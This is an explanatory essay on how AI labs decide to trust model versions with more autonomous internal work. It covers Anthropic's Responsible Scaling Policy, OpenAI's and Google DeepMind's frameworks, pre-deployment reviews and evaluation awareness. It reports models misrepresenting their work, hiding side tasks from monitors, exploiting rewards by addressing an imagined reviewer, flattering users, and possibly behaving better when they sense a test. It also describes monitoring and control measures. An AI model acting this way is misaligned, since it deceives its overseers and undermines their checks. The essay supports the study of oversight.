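# How AI labs decide which model versions to trust with more sensitive and autonomous work

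## What it means to promote a model version

An AI lab is a company or research group, such as Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) or Google DeepMind, that trains large AI models. The leading labs now finish new versions of their models every few weeks. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version may answer questions in a test window, edit the company's own code, run experiments overnight unsupervised, or serve millions of customers. An *access level* is a defined combination of tasks, tools, permissions, users and supervision. A *promotion* is a decision to let a version work at a more sensitive or more autonomous access level. Labs mostly speak of "deployment" or "release", but those words suggest a product launch, and much of the most consequential use happens before a launch or without one.

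### Versions and configurations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights, and a *model version* is one fixed set of trained weights. Any further training produces a new version. Labs also call a version a snapshot, because they save copies of the weights at various points during training.

A single product name often covers several versions of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI providers disclose about changes to their models, distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging artifact. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new training, in the year after it put the model into ChatGPT (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025), but users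 saw the same name throughout. A system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and their results, can also cover several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mostly describes the final snapshot, but some of its results come from earlier snapshots and some from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

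A *configuration* is a model version together with everything it runs with, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's input), tools, permissions and safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. In its developer documentation, *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay the same for the lifetime of that ID and that an updated version gets a new one. It also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text) can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. A customer who keeps using one ID therefore keeps the same model version, but other parts of the configuration can still change.

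An approval has to cover both the model's weights and the setting they are used in, because the same weights may be fairly harmless in a chat window and a serious hazard with write access to a company's servers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) makes this point about internal deployment, meaning use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems. An internal system can carry a very different risk from the public product built on the same model, because it often has fewer safeguards and much wider access.

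### What further training can change

A developer who retrains a model to fix one fault can't be sure that the rest of its behavior will stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Those weights also produce everything else the model does, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in another.

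OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found that the main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". During training, creature words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the tic by reusing model-written text that contained it.

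GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI worked this out, and it had picked up the habit of mentioning goblins. To suppress the habit, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding agent. This changed the configuration but not the model version, so the habit returns if someone removes the instruction.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the combination seems to have caused the problem. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy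 and released the update anyway. Within days the company patched the system prompt, then spent about 24 hours returning everyone to the previous version.

Both cases concern tone, which millions of users notice quickly. A small change in training is weak evidence of a small change in behaviour, and a change in how a model handles passwords or reports failed experiments could take much longer to surface. Neither episode gives much reason to expect that ordinary checks would find such a change first.

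### Capability, propensity and affordances

Three terms help specify what worries a lab about promoting a model. *Capability* is what the model is able to do. *Propensity* is how often it tends to behave in a certain way. *Affordances* are what it can access or do in a particular setting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of affordances from earlier work, as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a model.

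*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses email to explain affordances. A model may have the skill to write and send a message, but it cannot send one without access to a mail system. Once it has an account, its propensity to send messages nobody wanted also matters. Suppose it does so once in every 10,000 tasks. If a cautious employee gives the model 100 tasks a week, an unwanted email goes out about once every two years. If the lab lets a large group of agents with the same propensity work through a million tasks a week, a hundred go out every week. If the agents can also reach the customer database, each mistake may do much more harm.

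Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, where "aligned" roughly means behaving as its developer intends. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Unwanted actions had become rarer, but the model was more capable, so each one could do more damage. Staff had also come to give it more ways to act and less supervision than earlier models. Good behaviour leads to wider access, which increases the harm that any remaining bad behaviour can do.

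Affordances are also what a lab controls most directly. Stix and colleagues sort them loosely into permissions to read material such as research code or data, to write new material such as code for training the next model, and to execute, for instance by adding that code to the company's systems without a person's review. A lab can withhold any of these in an afternoon, while changing a propensity takes more training, with the uncertainties just described.

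### A typical sequence of access levels

The table gives a composite sequence. Actual labs draw the lines in different places.

| Access level | Who uses the version | What is new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Small testing group | Safety, security and research staff | First real users; no general access to company systems |
| Staff agents with company tools | Employees across the lab | The model can read and change internal code and run commands |
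| Large-scale unattended research | Many agents at once, with people checking afterwards | Long tasks, large amounts of computing power, little live supervision |
| Trusted outside partners | Vetted organisations | Other people's systems, which the lab sees less well |
| General release | Any customer | Strangers, some of them malicious |
| Government or other critical use | Agencies, infrastructure operators | Errors can have very large consequences |

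Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, and OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months. Companies do this partly for testing and partly for commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab's own researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more inside the lab than outside, where competitors can use it as well. Pistillo (2025), in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that exclusive internal use can be temporary or can last for a model's whole lifetime.

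Some versions follow a different sequence, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which went from evaluations and expert testing to a trial with a few ordinary users, then to everyone. A version can also be demoted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that was in limited internal use. The company paused that use after failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured, and later restored it.

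The table's rows are also not in order of risk. An agent running unattended research may have permissions that no public chatbot will have, but the public chatbot is exposed to untrustworthy users. Moving from the third row to the fifth therefore removes some risks and adds others. Outsiders can see little of the upper rows, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little specific guidance on what labs should reveal about them.

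Claude Mythos Preview is an example of such a sequence. Anthropic first made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review during which only a small testing group could use it. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a limited outside release. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software would use the model to find and fix security flaws. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Because the model was so good at breaking into software, Anthropic did not plan a general release.

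### Three decisions that look alike

People use the same words, "we're rolling it out", for decisions that rest on quite different evidence.

In the simplest case, *the same version moves up a level*. For example, once the testing group has finished with a snapshot, staff may be allowed to use it as an agent with company tools. The lab's evidence so far is about these same weights, but the lab doesn't know how the model will behave in the new setting, where it can do things it could not do when it earned its good record.

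In other cases, *a new version takes over the access level its predecessor held*. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as the successor to Claude Fable 5, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The lab knows the setting well but doesn't yet know how the new weights behave in it. A succession can look like routine maintenance because no permissions formally change. Customers may not notice it either. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the Chinese lab DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" continuously available while the model behind it went through multiple versions. But the access level seldom stays the same. If the new version is better, it gradually rises without anyone approving the change, because people give the model harder tasks and watch it less, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

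Finally, a lab may *offer the same weights with fewer safeguards*. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers that let qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with reduced blocking classifiers. Its paired releases of a Fable model for general customers and a Mythos model for Glasswing participants also sort users by trust. Relaxing a classifier changes the configuration but not the model version. However, a clean record built up behind classifiers is partly due to the classifiers. Labs normally train a helpful-only model differently, so it is a separate version that needs its own checks.

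Real cases combine these. Mythos Preview moved from staff to partners over the six weeks between February and April. But Anthropic adjusted the training at several points during development, after earlier versions had taken reckless actions, and the final version was not the one staff had started with. The six weeks of internal use before the announcement were therefore spread across more than one set of weights, all called "Mythos Preview".

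That leaves labs with two difficulties, and easing one tends to worsen the other. The first is that re-verification, which means repeating or renewing safety checks after something has changed, takes a lot of work. For the Mythos Preview alignment assessment alone, Anthropic reports many hundreds of hours of expert time, manual inspection of hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and the generation of tens or hundreds of thousands more. A lab can hardly repeat all of that for every snapshot. It could reduce this work by relying on a version's track record, the evidence that builds up from its actual use. The second difficulty is that labs often replace a version before it has a long record. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and was already offering Claude Opus 5.5 by 6 October, less than eleven weeks later. Turnover may be even faster inside a lab because, as Kwon and Casper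 observe, internal systems can change continuously, without the fixed releases that outside customers expect.

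## Setting the access levels and naming who decides

The leading labs each cover part of this decision in a published frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities the lab worries about, the protections it plans to have ready when a model reaches them, and the people who sign off. These frameworks deal with catastrophic dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and contain little about access levels. To find out who may let a new version run unattended overnight on the research cluster, a reader has to piece the answer together from clauses that are mostly about other questions.

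### Anthropic's rules for internal models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. Two of its four areas of danger apply directly to internal promotions. The first, *misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings*, covers models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are skilled enough at subterfuge to plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The second is *automated R&D*. That threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated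 research.

The main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It describes the company's models as they stood on a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. The report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks in those two areas could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

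That phrase is the nearest thing in the policy to an access level. It describes a use rather than a test score, so staff can in principle see whether a model falls under it. But the policy doesn't specify how many agents or hours make research large-scale, or how little human checking makes it fully autonomous. If people skim a summary of the agents' work every morning, a lab could argue that the agents aren't fully autonomous.

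A second rule covers the months between Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual internal model within 30 days of determining that the model's risks could significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The model is already in use when the 30 days begin. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a single-model analysis of Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using an early version of the model. An earlier version of the policy applied then. Under the present wording, whether six weeks was too long would depend on when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy doesn't require the company to publish that date.

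Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the board.

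The board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report themselves only if a *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that AI systems like Anthropic's impose a high risk across the industry, but that Anthropic adds relatively little because other developers' models would pose much of that risk anyway. Who decides therefore depends on how the promotion is justified, not on how much power the model gets. If the chief executive and the officer consider a promotion safe in absolute terms, the two of them decide alone.

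| Rule in version 3.4 | Who acts | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of "relevant" development and deployment decisions | Responsible Scaling Officer | Before a promotion |
| Delay of development and deployment, in some competitive situations | Anthropic as a company | Before, but only for the most capable models |
| Analysis of a single internal model | Anthropic publishes it | Up to 30 days after a determination about a model already in use |
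| Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | Mostly after, though approval also covers later plans |
| Approval of a Risk Report that leans on marginal risk | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | With the Risk Report |
| Review of internal deployments made since the last Risk Report | Authors of the next Risk Report | After, often by months |

Only the first row is a general requirement for approval before a promotion, and it consists of a few words in a list of the officer's duties. The policy doesn't define "relevant" or set a minimum of evidence for the approval. The same officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Anthropic has reduced that last overlap by letting staff report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

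Under the last row, Anthropic has to discuss how it made each of those deployment decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what has come out since. Even after the fact, this is useful because it can expose a bad promotion and make Anthropic more careful with the next one, though it can't undo what the model did in the meantime.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches *High* needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework also covers significant agents that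 only staff will use, if they substantially advance capability.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external launch. This version extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. The company's governance bodies give the approval. Both labs have revised their frameworks before, and later versions may differ on these points.

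OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers are based mainly on what a model can do, while Anthropic's minimum rule for internal models is based on what the lab is using the model for. This difference matters for promotion because moving an unchanged version from supervised coding to unattended research doesn't change its capability scores, so a trigger based on capability alone would not be set off by the move. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem, since it also applies when the conditions of an existing model's deployment change significantly.

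Capability triggers do affect releases. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had those capabilities, which is how a cautious threshold should work. But OpenAI made the judgement itself, which is typical. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing at these labs remains in-house.

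### Fixed thresholds or argued assessments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was simpler to state. It defined levels of capability and matched them with required protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

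The company loosened this in stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also demoted its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation, because it had come to believe that those abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require the higher protections. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company use interim measures if it couldn't install the required safeguards immediately.

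Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the policy more than earlier revisions had. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. The policy still has capability thresholds, but when a model crosses one, it now mostly calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, whereas earlier versions required controls.

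Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The second is that it found lists of controls for future models too rigid, because nobody yet knows in detail which tests will reveal a danger or which protections will work. Its experience with the older thresholds supports this. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI R&D threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

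In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his later commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find some other way around it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously risky, he expects the lab to treat the model as though it had crossed. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but complains that labs change them too readily when a decision is pending, and that a commitment is worth little unless its maker will sacrifice something to keep it.

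The same critic had been sceptical of Risk Reports but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming detail it could have withheld. This is evidence for the new approach, since a simple pass mark would not have produced that information.

The automated R&D threshold is a good test of the dispute because it includes a number. Anthropic defines doubled progress as a year in which AI advances as much as it would in two years at the baseline pace. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubled progress would mean achieving that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress.

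Even so, Anthropic had to clarify the definition in April 2026 and revise it in July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows because of other obstacles. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. This reading is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross, and the change came a week before the coverage date of the next Risk Report.

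The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the unredacted Risk Report implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". When an estimate is this close to the threshold, a fixed number is of little help in deciding whether the models have crossed it, and Anthropic seems right that judgement is unavoidable here.

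Later events favour the critics. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It was still "evaluating the implications". The policy lists plans for this point, such as logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, but none of these plans takes a model off any task.

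Anthropic also didn't identify a model whose access should change when it determined that it had crossed the threshold. Its promises to delay for competitive reasons apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross this threshold. But the company based its finding on a trend across models, including some that don't exist yet. A day earlier, as Zinner notes, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

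In the same month, however, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The delay shows that a lab can hold back without a rule that forces it to, but relying on such decisions is risky because nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy or complained if it hadn't happened. Amodei himself now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). By Mathur's account, the requirements would apply before a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

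The number in a threshold therefore matters less than whether crossing it has a definite consequence. Anthropic had good reasons to stop specifying years in advance what future models would need. But it could have kept a default, such as a model losing its most autonomous access until someone signs off again, without predicting which safeguards would be adequate.

### Model 2 under these rules

Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to Axios, the company had no plans to release it, but staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. A model like this is hard to cover with the rules because no launch will expose it to outside testers or customers.

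Model 2 was better than its predecessors, though how much better depends on the measure. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose the root causes of problems that Anthropic had already solved internally, Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. On the company's general capability index, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier Risk Reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

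The disclosure rules worked tolerably well. Anthropic covered Model 2 in detail, either because its agentic work counted as large-scale autonomous research or because the company judged its risks high enough. Outsiders learned of it on 14 August, 30 days after the coverage date, the longest gap the policy allows.

The rule on single-model analyses might never have applied to Model 2. Anthropic called it "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and a modest gain may not meet the rule's "significantly exceed" threshold. Several modest gains in a row would add up, since the comparison is with models that Anthropic has publicly analysed rather than with the last internal one. But each new Risk Report raises that baseline, so a lab that improves its internal models in small steps could go from one Risk Report to the next without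 having to publish an analysis in between.

Anthropic held a short review before the promotion. According to Mowshowitz, it consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders and relied mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints, which are snapshots from earlier in training. Anthropic then tried Model 2 in places with better controls before using it more widely. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but wonders whether the main review should come before internal use rather than after it, if internal use is the most dangerous stage. He concedes that gathering new evidence on the final snapshot would be expensive.

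The Italian site Assodigitale, in *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l'uso ai soli processi interni* (2026), adds that Anthropic saw no sign of worse alignment than in Mythos 5 when it approved internal use. It also reports that the company did not run its full set of tests, because it planned no release. Whether that was reasonable depends on which tests it skipped. A lab has less need to test how a model responds to malicious strangers if no stranger will ever use it. But the lack of a release would be a poor reason to skip tests for sabotage or deception, since Anthropic's own policy locates that danger first inside AI companies.

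Version 3.4 therefore required Anthropic to explain Model 2 to the public, but contained little about whether staff should get it. The review, the cautious first stage and the choice of tests were company practice, which Anthropic could change without amending the policy.

### The decision record

Anthropic has to explain its internal deployment decisions in later Risk Reports, and it can do that well only if someone recorded the reasons at the time. A page or two per promotion would be enough if it included these entries.

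| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact snapshot, by identifier; a family name such as "Mythos" is too vague |
| Configuration | System prompt, tools, permissions, classifiers and monitoring |
| Level | Permitted tasks and users, with limits in numbers: how many agents, for how long, with how much human checking |
| Evidence | Each result the decision relies on, the snapshot it came from, and any tests the lab skipped, with the reason |
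| Dissent | Objections, who raised them, and the answer they got |
| Signatory | A named person with the power to refuse |
| Conditions for withdrawal | What would suspend the approval, who can act on it, and when the approval expires |

Most of these entries take little effort. Recording the snapshot behind each piece of evidence is simple bookkeeping, and it would show how much of the case for a model like Model 2 rests on its earlier checkpoints. The configuration entry takes more effort, because it is of little use if people can start the same model with looser settings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls Anthropic is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

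Objections are easy to set aside when no failed test supports them, as happened with expert testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If the record includes each objection and the name of the person who raised it, the signatory has to answer it, and reviewers can later see whose judgment was good. Anthropic already sends internal feedback on each Risk Report to the chief executive and the officer, and then to the board and the Trust, and it could do the same for promotions. When people disagree, as they did over the R&D threshold, the record should show the disagreement.

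The person who signs off shouldn't be the head of the team that most wants to use the model. This may be hard to arrange in a small lab, and even in a large one almost everyone benefits from a better coding agent. The best available choice is probably an officer whose job doesn't depend on the research schedule, with a deputy who can suspend access at night or on weekends.

A lab could recover some of what fixed thresholds offered by setting conditions for withdrawing access. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic for "if-then" commitments, in which the company says beforehand what it will do if a specified event occurs. These are hard to write for unknown models several years away, but much easier for one snapshot at one access level over the next six weeks. For example, a lab could write that if monitoring finds an agent switching off its own logging, all agents on that version lose write access to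 company code the same day, and only the officer can restore it.

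## Testing a candidate before staff can use it as an agent

Nobody has used a new candidate yet, so the evidence for its first promotion has to come from tests. Until early 2026, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, and early snapshots went straight into coding agents. Some of those agents run in *auto mode*, in which the agent doesn't ask a person to approve each action and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous.

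Anthropic changed this practice in February 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which had improved so much during training that a misaligned version might have done real damage from inside the company's systems. Anthropic wrote in its April risk analysis that staff used the model extensively as an autonomous agent. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the analysis considered, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely only on restricting what the model could do and needed some evidence about how it would behave.

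### The 24-hour review

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and gave access only to a small testing group. Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The system card describes eight of them.

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
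|---|---|
| Automated audit, in which an AI auditor puts the candidate through invented situations | Harmful, deceptive or reckless behaviour |
| The same kind of audit with the model's internal sense of being in a test suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on recognising the test |
| Tests of skills useful for evading safeguards | Whether monitoring would catch the model if it misbehaved |
| Checks for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, on dangerous-capability tests | Hidden abilities that would make other scores too reassuring |
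| Measurement of how much the model can work out without writing anything down | How much planning could escape people who read its written reasoning |
| Replay of a week of real coding-agent prompts | Behaviour on ordinary staff work |
| Review of recent behaviour in training | Bad habits that had already appeared, such as cheating on tasks |
| Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys | Willingness to take part in the most damaging thefts |

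Several of these tests measure skill rather than behaviour, and their results help a lab decide how far to trust the other tests. For example, a clean audit is fairly strong evidence that a model has little to hide if the model hides things badly, but weaker evidence if it hides them well.

The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before Anthropic lifted the block. The published account names no individual who made the decision.

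### What the testers found and missed

The testers found no evidence that the model had consistent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's, and they recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal weights or root keys. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it.

However, the snapshot was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan something without leaving a readable trace. It sometimes misrepresented its work by reporting steps it hadn't completed or submitting mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. The testers could still detect such cases, but the model's competence made them harder to spot.

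The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring staff's use of the model afterwards. The company later looked into why and found that its AI auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions convincingly, and long sessions worried it most. The 24-hour review window also limits how long a test session can run. In the cybersecurity incidents discussed below, Anthropic reports that single runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest wouldn't have fitted into the review.

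Many of the worst behaviours are also rare. If a model does something reckless once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has only about a 9.5% chance of catching even one case (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Testers can run more sessions, but producing thousands of long, realistic ones in a day is hard.

Anthropic also had few testers, because it restricted access to limit the damage a bad model could do. A small group can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company will give a model. With only a day to test, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

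Comparison with the previous model was also falsely reassuring. Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated a model's propensities, but those tests don't measure the risk that comes with greater skill and wider use.

Anthropic called the review a coarse go/no-go check but still considers it worthwhile. It does seem worthwhile for catching gross failures, such as a willingness to steal model weights. But while passing the review supports closely monitored use by staff, it is little evidence of how the model would behave when working unattended. Anthropic's planned improvements include rehearsing the review on an even earlier snapshot, to find faults in the tests, and running more tests inside the software that real agents run in.

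### The record for later models

Anthropic wrote in April that it would repeat the review for future models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. Its system cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September list no such review in their contents, though the company may have run the reviews without describing them.

All three cards report a full alignment assessment before release. Anthropic reported "over a hundred hours" of expert time for Mythos 5, compared with "many hundreds" for Mythos Preview. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that people did less of the assessment. Anthropic had some reason to use less expert time, because Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 later behaved the worst among the models in the cybersecurity incidents. There is no evidence that another few hundred hours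 would have revealed this, but the small gain in capability clearly did not guarantee similar behaviour.

### Evaluation awareness

A test predicts how a model will act in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Sometimes a model writes this down in its reasoning, where a tester can read it, but a model can also recognize that it might be in a test without mentioning it.

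Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview using white-box methods, which examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Its tools included activation verbalizers, which turn those numbers into plain-language descriptions. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, the company found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure cannot be used to identify a trend.

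Anthropic considered the share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test, 29%, low enough to leave it with a reasonably complete picture when combined with its other evidence. Whether that is right depends on which transcripts make up the 29%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, but never when it suspects a test. If its suspicions are spread at random, the suite will show misbehaviour in 0.71% of transcripts, which underestimates the problem only modestly. But a scenario that gives the model a tempting chance to steal or deceive is more likely to look staged, so the 29% could include most of the tests in which the model would otherwise misbehave.

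Testers can check whether a model's good behaviour depends on knowing it is being tested. They suppress its internal sense of being in a test and run the same scenarios again. If the model behaves worse, some of its earlier good behaviour depended on that knowledge. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and saw no dramatic change. It also ran audits with real sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and Anthropic's own code, and the model seemed to have trouble telling these audits from real work. Staff who tried the model had not run into frequent problems or new kinds of problems either. Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of being tested probably hadn't significantly undermined the assessment.

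However, Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. When testers asked it to identify evaluations, it often could, both in Anthropic's tests and in those of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness also gave conflicting results. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

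Mowshowitz thinks evaluation awareness could undermine alignment tests quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. This is a strong objection. A harmless model behaves much the same whether or not it notices the test, but a dangerous model would have the most reason to behave differently, and it is the one testers most need to catch. An average across ordinary models doesn't show how such a model would act.

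The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that Anthropic underestimated that earlier model's evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic encountered a mild version of this problem when it asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of Mythos 5's alignment assessment. Anthropic judged the review slightly warmer than Mythos Preview's own list of concerns merited.

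A model can also learn during training to tailor its output to whoever is scoring it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Such habits can make test results look better than the model's ordinary work, and they are easier to deal with before the final snapshot exists.

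### Evaluations that reached real systems

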